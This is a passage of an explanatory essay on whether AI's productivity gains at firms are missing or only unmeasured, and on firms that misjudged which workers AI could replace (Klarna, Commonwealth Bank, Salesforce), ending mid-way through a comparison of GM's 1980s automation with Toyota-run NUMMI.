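Workers who use AI often report that it saves them time, but most executives see no effect on their firm's productivity. In a European Central Bank survey of about 20,000 people in 11 countries, AI users reported saving a median of three hours a week, or nearly 8% of their working time, according to The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026).

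If these workers are right, their employers should benefit somehow. But the workers may be wrong, and AI may save them little or no time. They may save time that the firm then loses, for instance because somebody has to check the AI's work. Or the firm may gain in ways its accounts don't record. A manager whose project shows no measured return needs to know which of these is true, because the right response could be to cancel the project, reorganise the work or keep better records.

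### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected the number of employees. The average productivity gain was 0.29%. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

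The 89% of firms that reported no effect include firms that don't use AI. If only users reported an effect, the 11% of firms that did so make up about one in six users. Many users had also adopted AI recently. In Britain, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% during 2025.

"Using AI" can also mean using it very little. Yotzov and colleagues counted any current use, from text generation to robotics, and found that 78% of American firms used AI. The US Census Bureau asks whether a business has used AI in the last two weeks. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that in October 2026 only 40.7% had, even among firms with at least 250 employees. Use within firms is uneven too. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in most occupations fewer than half of American workers use generative AI for their jobs.

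The wording of the productivity question matters even more. Yotzov and colleagues asked about "the volume of sales per employee", which rises only if sales grow or the number of employees falls. Nearly all the firms said AI had not changed their staffing, so AI could have raised this measure only by increasing sales. Processing invoices faster does not help an insurer sell more policies, for example, so the measure would miss that gain.

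The results were very different in a New Zealand government survey of nearly 10,000 businesses, where almost 60% of those using AI said it had increased worker productivity, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026). Nearly 90% of the businesses using AI reported no change in employment, much as in the four-country survey. The New Zealand survey came about a year later, when the systems were better, which may explain part of the difference. But a manager can also see staff getting through more work without seeing any change in sales per employee.

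Executives would struggle to notice a small effect of AI on sales. Suppose sales per employee at a typical firm vary by about 5% from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. By a common rule of thumb, researchers would need about 4,400 firms with AI and 4,400 without it to detect a 0.3% effect reliably. A finance director has only one firm to look at, so a report of "no effect" often means that the director couldn't see one.

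### One group of executives, two answers

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) measured productivity in two ways at the same firms. At the end of 2025, they asked nearly 750 American financial executives to estimate how much AI had changed output per worker and, separately, how much it had changed revenue and employment. They then subtracted the employment change from the revenue change to get an implied productivity gain.

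| | Gain executives reported | Gain implied by revenue and employment |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.0% | 1.8% |

Executives' own estimates of revenue and staffing for 2025 accounted for only a third of the productivity gain they thought they had made. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue lags behind productivity and does not yet reflect improvements in quality. They point out that in each industry group, the gain executives reported for 2025 roughly equals the gain implied by their revenue and staffing estimates for 2026, which would fit a delay of about a year.

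This pattern is suggestive, but the 2026 figures are executives' forecasts from the same survey, so they show only that executives expect the revenue to come. Executives may also have overestimated the effect on output per worker, which is harder to check than revenue. On both measures the median firm gained nothing in 2025, so a minority of firms account for the average gains.

The firms' motives explain part of the gap. Executives rated more efficient production as the most important reason for investing in AI, and lower labour costs as one of the least important. If a firm doesn't intend to cut staff, the gain will not show up as a lower wage bill.

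Companies' public statements don't help much in determining whether productivity gains are missing or only unmeasured, because companies whose shareholders want to hear about AI have a reason to credit it for gains. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, but the effect is not clear in national data.

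### Trials that measured the work itself

Researchers can avoid these problems by measuring the work directly. In the best-known early study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond examined a software firm that gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it. Across more than 5,000 agents, access raised the number of problems resolved per hour by about 15%, and the least experienced agents gained most.

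Such a gain is unusually easy to find in a call centre. The software counts every case, and agents who finish early take the next call, so the time they save immediately becomes output. With the 15% gain, the same calls would need about 13% fewer hours of work, but this shows up in the firm's accounts only if the firm employs fewer agents or gives them other work.

A trial with programmers shows that people's own estimates of productivity gains can be wrong. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran the trial in early 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task (Language Log, *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Access to AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026), but the developers believed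 that it had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

If experts can believe they are saving time when they are losing it, workers who report saving hours in surveys may be wrong too. But the trial was small, its tools are now old, and people who know a project thoroughly have less to gain from help with it.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9%.

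METR considers even these results unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the developers and tasks that AI helped most. Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers worked on something else while an agent ran and then could not say how long the first task had taken.

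### What happened to the time that Danish workers saved

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) covers 11 occupations that AI chatbots could easily affect, such as accountants, office clerks and teachers. The study surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users estimated that they saved an average of 2.8% of their working time, far less than the gains of 15% or more that trials had often found. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that trials concentrated on the occupations where chatbots help most, and that many ordinary workers lack the favourable conditions of an experiment.

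Hardly any of the gain reached workers' pay. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a later version of the study, compared users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared. It ruled out average effects of more than 2% on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch.

This doesn't show that employers gained nothing. The earlier version estimated that 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. A worker who saves 2.8% of her time and receives 5% of its value gets a pay rise of 0.14%, and her employer could keep the rest. Humlum and Vestergaard had firms' financial records only up to 2022, so they could not check whether sales or output had risen.

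When asked what they had done with the time they saved, 85% of the Danish chatbot users said they had spent it on other tasks, about 30% had spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% had taken more breaks or leisure. The employees in Huxiu's account who walked their dogs seem to be exceptions, unless the Danish workers were reluctant to admit taking time off.

Some of the other tasks existed only because of AI. Of the new AI-related tasks workers described, 35% involved checking the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and about 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. Many teachers, including some who had never used a chatbot, now spent time detecting homework that students had written with AI. A school could therefore lose staff time to AI even if it had not bought any AI tools.

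Checking AI output remained a problem in 2026. In the European Central Bank's June survey, 56% of AI users said they completed more work, according to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026). The others most often blamed the extra time they spent reviewing AI output. A more reliable system would need less review, so this loss has a technical cause. Time spent fitting AI into the workplace is more like a complementary investment and should fall once the system is running.

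A firm can also benefit from saved time by hiring fewer people. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) followed Danish firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further below its earlier trend than employment at firms without AI. The gap came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, and from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In occupations exposed to AI, employment was 25% below trend.

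If these firms produced as much as they would have with more staff, they saved a great deal, but their accounts would not show it, because accounts do not list the wages of people a firm never hired. They may instead have hired less because business was poor. A firm that was growing unusually fast when it adopted AI would probably have slowed down anyway.

Humlum and Vestergaard found no such effect on employment, but their records ended in December 2024, and they compared workplaces by whether employers encouraged chatbot use. The gap Bonin and colleagues measured was still widening in 2025.

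Evidence up to 2025 suggests that the gains were partly missing and partly unmeasured. A typical user probably saved a few per cent of working time but spent some of it on checking and other new tasks, and the rest was too small to see in a firm's sales. This evidence mostly concerns AI that helps workers. A project that automates a whole job should produce a larger saving that is easier to find.

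### The bottleneck sum

Even a large saving on one task can have little effect on the whole process. If a step takes up a share *s* of the total time and AI makes it *k* times as fast, the process takes this fraction of its former time:

1 − *s* + *s*/*k*

Suppose the car insurer needs 100 minutes of work to settle an invoice, and reading it takes 20 of them. An AI system that halves the reading time saves 10 minutes, or 10% of the total. If the same clerks do every step, they can now settle about 11% more invoices. Even a system that read invoices instantly would shorten the process by only 20%.

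The same arithmetic applies to software, where Dubach puts coding at 25% to 35% of development work. Doubling the speed of coding would therefore shorten development by 12.5% to 17.5%. The remaining time depends on how quickly people can agree on requirements, review the code and test it.

The result is worse when different people do different steps, because the slowest step limits total output. Suppose three clerks each read 100 invoices a day, and five others each approve 40 payments a day. The readers can handle 300 invoices a day, but the approvers only 200. The insurer is considering an AI system that would double the readers' speed. The insurer could also move one reader to approvals.

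| | Reading capacity | Approval capacity | Invoices settled per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| AI system only | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| Move one clerk only | 200 | 240 | 200 |
| AI system and move one clerk | 400 | 240 | 240 |

Neither the AI system nor moving a clerk raises output alone, but together they raise it by 20%. A manager who tried only the AI system would conclude that it had failed, although a trial of the readers' work would show that it had doubled their speed. The cause is partly organisational, because the insurer could fix the problem by moving one person, and partly technical, because an AI system that also approved payments would fix it too.

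Extra capacity also does not increase output if there is no more work. If only 200 invoices arrive each day, the insurer can't settle 240. It can use the extra capacity to pay garages sooner, make fewer mistakes or employ fewer clerks, but only the reduction in clerks is certain to appear in its accounts.

Firms that are short of customers rather than staff may gain more from AI that helps them sell. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese e-commerce platform that built generative AI into its sellers' software in 2024. The study compared small sellers who adopted it with similar sellers who did not, before and after adoption. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mostly through a 47% increase in orders, and sellers spent less staff time on each order.

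The platform had done the integration work for these sellers and already recorded every order. The result shows that AI can produce large gains for firms and that researchers can detect them. It is weaker evidence about an insurer's back office, where faster work brings in no new customers.

### Why accounts miss real gains

The simplest reason is that nobody measured the work beforehand. The insurer never recorded how long an invoice took, so it can only ask the clerks whether the AI system saves time, and their estimates could be as wrong as those of METR's developers. A firm can easily avoid this by timing a sample of the work for a month or two before a project starts. Afterwards it is usually too late, unless old computer logs contain the times.

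Improvements in quality are harder to measure. Some developers in METR's second trial said the quality of their work, such as how much documentation or how many tests they produced, differed depending on whether they could use AI. Time per task doesn't capture these differences, and revenue doesn't reflect an improvement until customers pay more or stay longer. A firm can partly fix this by having someone score a sample of work without knowing whether AI helped produce it, but an improvement that customers don't notice still won't lead them to pay more.

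Savings also come in amounts too small for a firm to use. In a 37-hour week, the 2.8% saved by the Danish users is about an hour, or 12 minutes a day. It would take 36 such workers to free up one full-time job, and a manager can't move 12 minutes from each of them to another department. The firm could instead give one kind of work entirely to the AI system and reassign the people who did it. But the system must be reliable enough to do that work alone, so better management can't always recover the time.

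Finally, firms tend to measure what is easy to count. NANDA found that budgets went to sales and marketing partly for this reason, and many firms in the Wharton survey tracked clicks and hours of use. Counting lines of code is just as misleading, because an AI system can write longer code that does nothing more. Such measures can as easily make a useless project look successful as hide the gains from a good one. The insurer would do better to track the full cost of each correctly paid invoice, including the time clerks spend checking the system and settling disputes.

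### Measuring a project's return

A project's return depends on both how much time it saves and what the firm does with that time. Suppose the insurer's system saves each of its twenty clerks five hours a week. Over 50 weeks that is 5,000 hours, worth $150,000 at $30 an hour. If the system costs $90,000 a year and the insurer uses all the hours for work it would otherwise have paid for, the insurer gains $60,000. If it uses only 40% of them that way, it loses $30,000, even though the system performs equally well.

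To find out how much time the system saves, the insurer needs to know what would have happened without it. A before-and-after comparison can mislead. Suppose the time per invoice falls from 20 minutes to 15 after the system arrives, but garages start using a clearer form in the same month. If the time also falls from 20 minutes to 18 in a team without the system, the form probably accounts for two of the five minutes saved and the system for three.

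A staggered rollout provides such a comparison with little extra work, because most firms can't introduce a system everywhere at once. The insurer could divide its clerks into four teams and give the system to one more team every two months. It should choose the order at random. Otherwise a manager will probably start with the keenest team, and nobody will know whether the system or the team made the difference. Four teams are very few, so one long illness could distort the result.

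The insurer could get a more precise answer by randomising invoices instead of teams. A computer would randomly assign each invoice, as it arrives, to either the AI system or a clerk for the first reading. If times vary by about 10 minutes around their average, the insurer would need roughly 180 invoices in each group to detect a saving of three minutes, or 1,600 to detect a saving of one. A busy department could process that many invoices in a few weeks.

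Randomising invoices measures the time for only one step, so it would miss the bottleneck in approvals. A rollout that gives each team its own readers and approvers would reveal it. Clerks who dislike working without AI may also put off the invoices they have to read themselves, as some of METR's developers did with their tasks. The insurer can limit this by assigning invoices automatically and counting the unfinished ones. It should also compare all the invoices assigned to each group, including those where a clerk ignored the system, because excluding those would make the system look better than it is in practice.

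When clerks use AI agents, the minutes a clerk spends are a poor measure of productivity, because one clerk may supervise several jobs at once. The insurer should instead track how many invoices a team settles correctly per week and what the team costs, including the AI system.

The last team must also wait long enough to get the system, because once every team has it, the insurer has no comparison group left. If productivity follows a J-curve and dips at first, the insurer will see only the dip in a short rollout. And if disputes over wrong payments take six months to surface, it will count those payments as successes in a two-month comparison.

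## Whether firms misjudged which workers AI could replace

Dismissing staff is much harder to undo than a wrong estimate of time saved, which a firm can correct by measuring again. If a car insurer dismisses its clerks and then finds that it still needs them, they may already have other jobs. Bussewitz (2026) reports for the Associated Press that firms are now rehiring after AI-related cuts, a trend nicknamed the "AI boomerang", although it is hard to know how common it is.

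### How the mistake happens

Suppose the insurer's job description for a clerk lists reading invoices, checking them against policies and entering the amounts to pay. In the pilot, the AI system does all three tasks correctly for 90% of invoices, so the manager concludes that two clerks could do the work of twenty.

But as in the earlier example, the unusual 10% of invoices take as much time as the other 90%. The clerks also spend a fifth of their time on work that nobody listed, such as calming angry garage owners or noticing that a garage has started charging for parts it never fitted.

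| Work | Clerks needed before | Clerks needed with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices | 8 | 0 |
| Unusual invoices | 8 | 8 |
| Unlisted work | 4 | 4 |
| Checking the system | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 14 |

The system can replace only six clerks. If the insurer dismisses eighteen, the remaining two will only have time to check the system's work.

This is easy to miss in a pilot, because the clerks are still there to deal with whatever the system gets wrong. Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Bussewitz that companies often miss the "invisible work" that employees do beyond their job descriptions. Companies also often fail to document their procedures well. Some of the undocumented knowledge is tacit, and the clerks take it with them when they are dismissed, so hiring other people may not bring it back.

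### Klarna's chatbot

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, launched a customer-service chatbot in early 2024. OpenAI supplied the chatbot, and its customer story *Klarna* reports that the chatbot handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. This was two thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their issues in under two minutes instead of 11, and were as satisfied as with human agents. The story also reports an estimated $40 million gain in profit for 2024.

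Many of the questions were easy. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later explained in a podcast summarised by the trade publication CX Dive that customers often just wanted to know whether they had paid. He also admitted that Klarna had not been especially good at automated phone menus and lists of common questions. March (2025), in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, takes this as a sign that the chatbot's results were less impressive than they first seemed, since better help pages might have removed some of the same work.

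Klarna's chatbot and its human agents got equal satisfaction scores, but the human agents were handling the harder questions, so the scores don't show that the chatbot could do an agent's whole job. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the chatbot in 2024, found that it recited Klarna's documents and quickly passed him on to a person, according to *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025).

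In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost, which had led to "lower quality", and that customers should always be able to reach a person. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carried the interview, describes a pilot with just two new remote agents. Klarna hoped that agents like them would eventually replace the few thousand it still used through outsourcing companies. It told Ivanova that, apart from the new freelance agents, it was still not replacing employees who left. Many headlines nonetheless treated Siemiatkowski's remarks as the end of Klarna's AI experiment.

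A week later Siemiatkowski said the headlines were wrong. *Klarna CEO* (Kantrowitz, 2025) reports him saying that the chatbot now handled 1.3 million errands a month, work that had previously taken about 800 people. It could also explain to customers why Klarna had refused them a service, which it could not do at launch. However, Klarna still relied partly on figures it had published after the first month, including the chatbot's two-thirds share of chats and the cut in resolution time from 11 minutes to two.

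Klarna's "equivalent agents" are a conversion from workload, not a count of people replaced. The launch figures work out at about 3,300 conversations per agent per month, and the 2025 figures at about 1,600 errands. An errand may take several conversations, and harder errands take longer, which could explain the difference, but Klarna has not published how it does the conversion.

Klarna kept adjusting its mix of people and AI. In September 2025 it moved marketing, engineering and legal staff into customer service (Fisher, 2025, *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service*). Two months later it said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025).

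By February 2026 Klarna was using AI for simple questions and recruiting its own customers as part-time agents for people who wanted human help. Siemiatkowski said nobody had lost a job because of the chatbot, since the agents it replaced worked for outsourcing companies and moved to other clients. He also expected Klarna's staff to fall from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% leave each year (Munis, 2026, *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*). In May 2025 he had expected about 2,500 staff within a year, but nine months later there were still about 3,000.

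Klarna is therefore a poor example of a firm reversing an automation project, because its chatbot is still in production and does more than it did at launch. Klarna misjudged how much of the remaining work it could handle cheaply, and corrected this by changing who did the difficult part.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision to cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. It had introduced the bot on its customer enquiries line in June 2025 and announced in July that it would cut the jobs as a result. They were half of a round of 90 job cuts, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reported.

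Even if that figure was right, it doesn't seem to justify 45 redundancies. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take about 330 hours, or nine full-time jobs. The calls would have needed to last about 50 minutes each to occupy 45 full-time staff. The bank may have expected the bot to take over many more calls later, but it had only a few weeks of results to base that on.

The union said calls were in fact rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes how it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. Both sides could have been right about the calls. If customers made 3,000 more calls a week and the bot handled 2,000 of them, the bot was working, but staff still had 1,000 more calls to answer.

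In August the bank apologised and said the jobs were not redundant after all, because its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It let the 45 workers keep their jobs, move to another role or leave with a payout, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

The bank blamed its own assessment and did not say that the bot had failed. This is good evidence of an organisational cause, since the bank could have avoided the mistake with the same bot by counting calls for longer. It is not conclusive, because the cuts might have worked if the bot had handled five times as many calls.

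### A reduction that has lasted

Salesforce, a business software company, seems to have replaced support work with AI without having to reverse the decision. In early 2025 it put its own AI agent, Agentforce, on its help site. That September, chief executive Marc Benioff said he had cut the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). AI and people each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with nearly identical satisfaction scores.

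The 4,000 were not all layoffs. Salesforce Ben, a site for users of the company's software, pointed out that Benioff had called the change a "rebalance" and said many people had moved to sales and other departments. About a year later, Salesforce reported that it had redeployed hundreds of support engineers and was not refilling other posts. Those redeployments account for far fewer than 4,000 jobs, so most of the reduction must have happened in other ways.

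Salesforce kept about 56% of its support staff to handle roughly half of the conversations, which left some extra time for harder cases. It also did not need the agent to answer everything, and the agent resolved 63% of the questions it received. But these figures come from Salesforce, which sells Agentforce. They show that the smaller team lasted, but they don't show whether customers with difficult problems got equally good help.

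### How many firms cut staff and rehired them

Public cases attract attention because they are unusual. Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer service and support leaders in October 2025 and found that only 20% had reduced agent numbers because of AI. Most had kept staffing steady while serving more customers.

In later results from the same survey, Gartner (2026) found that 31% of leaders had made or were planning layoffs because of AI by early 2027, and that 63% were reducing staff gradually by not replacing people who left. The 20% figure may therefore leave out many departments where reductions had only just begun or where leaders didn't attribute them to AI.

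A separate Gartner survey covered 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) says that 80% of the companies that had tried AI or other autonomous technology reported cutting jobs, but that those with high returns had done so at nearly the same rate as those with low or negative returns. The highest gains came from companies that used AI to make workers more productive.

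If AI could simply take over the work, companies that cut staff should have higher returns, because they would save the wages. The cuts may have caused problems that used up the savings. They may also have been too small to affect returns, since Gartner's analyst described them as mostly one-off and "in small amounts".

The rehiring surveys cover only firms that had already cut jobs, so their percentages are much higher. In February 2026, Careerminds, which sells support for dismissed workers, polled 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs in the past year. Among organisations with AI-led layoffs, about a third had refilled between a quarter and half of the posts, and another 36% had refilled more than half, according to HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*.

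In the same survey, only 21% of respondents said AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems, but another 66% said it had successfully replaced some of them. An organisation that cut 100 jobs and refilled 40 could appear in a headline about regret even though AI was still doing the work of 60 people.

Robert Half, a recruitment company, surveyed 2,000 hiring managers and found that 29% of companies had rehired for the same roles they had eliminated. TechSpot reports that about 40% of the managers said AI could not replace knowledge of the organisation, and 38% said they had underestimated the need for people to check quality. These answers fit the insurer's example well, but Robert Half earns money when firms hire. Its 29% also counts companies that refilled any of the eliminated roles, whereas Careerminds asked companies how many they had refilled.

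SHL, which sells recruitment tests, also says the reversals are happening. Its vice president Lucy Beaumont told Bussewitz that companies don't always announce them, because shareholders may have liked the original cuts. If she is right, there are more reversals than the public cases show.

### The 55% who regret it

The most widely repeated figure is that 55% of employers regret laying off workers for AI. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, credits it to Forrester, while others credit it to Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software. In Orgvue's 2025 survey, 55% of the business leaders who had made staff redundant because of AI admitted they had made wrong decisions about those redundancies.

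The matching percentages suggest that both versions come from one survey, so they should not count as independent findings. The wording also changed between versions, which matters because a leader who dismissed the wrong ten people, or gave them too little notice, made a wrong decision about redundancies but may still be glad to have cut ten jobs. The 55% is a share of leaders who had made such cuts, not of all employers.

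Stan reports the 55% alongside a Forrester forecast that firms will quietly reverse half of the layoffs they attribute to AI, rehiring offshore or at much lower pay. Gartner forecasts that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI will rehire for similar work under different job titles. Readers can easily mistake these forecasts for counts of rehiring that has already happened.

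The two forecasts also measure different things, since Gartner's counts companies that rehire and Forrester's counts layoffs that are reversed. If ten companies each dismiss 100 people and five of them later rehire ten each, half of the companies have rehired, as Gartner predicts, but only 5% of the layoffs have been reversed, far below the half that Forrester predicts. Gartner's forecast will also be hard to check, because someone will have to decide whether a "customer success adviser" does similar work to the support agent who left.

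### Layoffs that only look like automation

Some employers blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, perhaps because they would rather tell investors that they are automating than that their sales are falling. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the practice "AI washing" in February 2026, though he said AI was also displacing some workers. Gartner's Kathy Ross said that broader economic conditions had influenced most of the recent job cuts.

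Other layoffs are related to AI but do not involve replacing workers with it. Angelo reports that Microsoft and Meta have said they needed to cut staff to free up cash while spending heavily on AI infrastructure. The outplacement company Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 49,135 layoffs attributed to AI in the first four months of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Angelo notes that this total includes cuts made to pay for AI, so AI did not take over all of those jobs.

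Klarna's headcount shows how AI can get credit for earlier job cuts. CX Dive writes that Klarna shrank from 7,000 to 3,000 staff by using AI. But Kantrowitz puts its headcount at 5,527 in December 2022. If both figures count the same kinds of staff, more than a third of the reduction had happened by then, within about a month of ChatGPT's release and over a year before Klarna launched its chatbot. Klarna also had another reason to save money, because its valuation had fallen from $45.6 billion to $6.7 billion by 2022.

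When firms falsely attribute job cuts to AI, they distort the number of reversals as well as replacements. Suppose 100 firms say they cut jobs because of AI, but only 40 did and the other 60 had lost customers. Later, 10 of the 40 rehire because the AI proves inadequate, and 30 of the 60 rehire because business recovers.

| | What a survey would find | What AI actually did |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that replaced staff with AI | 100 | 40 |
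| Firms that reversed the replacement | 40 | 10 |
| Reversal rate | 40% | 25% |

The survey can also make the AI seem more successful than it was. If business never recovers at the 60 firms, the measured reversal rate will be 10%.

Layoff counts also miss some real replacements. Klarna's chatbot displaced agents at outsourcing companies, and many of the service leaders Gartner surveyed were leaving posts empty. Information Age lists Klarna among firms that replaced their own staff with AI and then rehired them, but the displaced agents had never been Klarna's employees, and the first two agents in the pilot were freelancers.

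### Bad judgement or limited technology

Managers are arguably to blame because they could have found the AI's limits before dismissing anyone. In the Careerminds survey, 52% of HR leaders said they had rehired for eliminated roles within six months. If problems appeared that quickly, a firm that ran the system alongside its full staff for six months would probably have found many of them. More than half of the HR leaders also said their organisations had not formally considered retraining or moving staff.

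But testing can miss rare problems. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 involves a policy exclusion that the system always misses, and the insurer tests it on 500 invoices. The chance that the test contains no such invoice is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. The insurer would need to test about 3,000 invoices to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It could need far more to find a dozen different rare problems.

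Waiting also costs money. Suppose keeping ten clerks for another six months costs $300,000, and dismissing them wrongly would cost $1 million in severance, recruitment and mistaken payments. The wages are wasted only if the clerks turn out to be unnecessary, so waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of needing them is above about 23% (0.3 ÷ 1.3). A manager who reasonably put that chance at 10% and then had to rehire was unlucky, so a reversal does not always show that the decision was bad.

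The argument for blaming the technology is that the same decision would have been right with a better system. More than half of the HR leaders in the Careerminds survey said AI had needed more human insight than they expected, while just over 20% said their tools had underperformed. The first answer can reflect a technical limit as well as a management error, because a tool that needs more human help than expected can't do the whole job. Once Klarna's chatbot could explain refusals, it took over work that had previously needed a person.

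Those who blame managers can reply that a better system doesn't help a firm that never found out what its staff do. If the insurer doesn't know that its clerks spot dishonest garages, it won't test whether the new system can. Under the definitions used here, many reversals have both organisational and technical causes, because either a more cautious staffing plan or a more capable system would have prevented them.

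The system's limits determine how many clerks the insurer needs. Here it needs 14, and no staffing plan would let it manage with two. But the insurer chooses how many to dismiss before it knows how many it needs. If 20% of its clerks leave each year, as at Klarna, and it replaces none of them, it will get from 20 to 14 in about 19 months without dismissing anyone. It can start replacing leavers sooner if unpaid invoices pile up, although it can't choose which clerks leave, and the most knowledgeable may go first.

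## What automation in car making and other mature industries shows

Car makers, like insurers, can lose their most knowledgeable staff, but the effects are easier to measure in car making. Car makers write down each step of assembly and count the hours spent on each car, and buyers report defects to independent surveys. The industry has also automated in several waves, so researchers can compare similar machines under different managers. Most of the older machines were robots that repeated fixed movements, so these comparisons are better evidence of how firms manage automation than of what today's AI can do.

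### General Motors' robots and the Fremont plant

In the 1980s General Motors (GM), then the world's largest car maker, tried to catch up with its Japanese competitors by automating. MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing*, recall enthusiastic predictions from the early 1980s that microprocessor-based technology would cut costs and improve quality.

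Estimates of GM's capital spending in the 1980s range from about $40 billion to $90 billion, depending on the years covered and how much spending besides automation they include. In 1986 one of GM's senior finance executives pointed out that the company could have bought both Toyota and Nissan with the roughly $35 billion it planned to spend over the next few years.

GM's showpiece was the Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in 1985 with about 260 robots. Press reports described robots that sprayed paint on each other and production lines that stopped for hours while technicians corrected the software. Months after opening, the plant was making about half the 60 cars an hour GM had planned.

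Part of the trouble was technical, because most robots of that time could not detect when a car was slightly out of position. But GM had also introduced new robots, software and car models in a new building all at once, which made it hard to find the cause of a stoppage.

Meanwhile, GM was getting much better results at a plant with far less new technology. It had closed its factory in Fremont, California, in 1982, after years of strikes and absenteeism of around 20%. In 1984 the factory reopened as NUMMI, a joint venture that Toyota managed. About 85% of its first workers had worked for GM at Fremont, and the same union represented them.

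At NUMMI, its joint venture with General Motors, Toyota organised workers into small teams, let any worker stop the line to deal with a fault, and asked the teams to write and improve their own work instructions. It also promised to avoid layoffs if it could. When sales fell in the late 1980s, NUMMI kept its surplus workers and trained them.

According to MacDuffie and Pil (2012), the first study to compare NUMMI with other plants corrected for differences in the plants' characteristics. It included GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) gives these figures for 1987:

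| Plant | Hours of assembly work per car | Assembly defects per 100 cars | Stock of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM Framingham | 31 | 135 | 2 weeks |
| NUMMI | 19 | 45 | 2 days |
| Toyota Takaoka | 16 | 45 | 2 hours |

NUMMI needed 39% fewer hours per car than Framingham and had a third as many defects. Its workers came mostly from one of GM's worst plants, so the workers can't have been the main cause of that plant's poor results.

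However, other things changed at Fremont besides management. NUMMI built a car that Toyota had designed, which was probably easier to assemble, and Toyota installed some new equipment. The workers had also just seen their plant close, which gave them a strong reason to make the new one succeed. NUMMI shows that a car plant could improve greatly without GM's robots, but not how much each of Toyota's changes contributed.

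GM was slow to apply the lesson elsewhere. Its share of the American market fell from 46% in 1980 to 20% in 2009, the year it went bankrupt, according to *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014). Helper and Henderson suggest that GM may have declined partly because it treated its factory workers and suppliers as interchangeable and believed it could divide expertise neatly between departments and ranks. A company that thinks this way will tend to see a robot as a cheaper worker and won't expect to lose knowledge when it installs one.

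### What set the best assembly plants apart

Four plants are too few to separate the effects of management and technology, so researchers expanded the comparison. By 1990 it covered about 70 plants belonging to 24 companies in 16 countries. MacDuffie (1995) analysed 62 of these plants in *Human Resource Bundles and Manufacturing Performance*.

He measured productivity as the hours of work needed to build a vehicle, adjusted for differences such as the vehicle's size. For quality, he used the defects that buyers reported and that an assembly plant could have caused. He also scored each plant on three groups of practices:

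- **Buffers:** how much stock and repair space the plant kept in case something went wrong.
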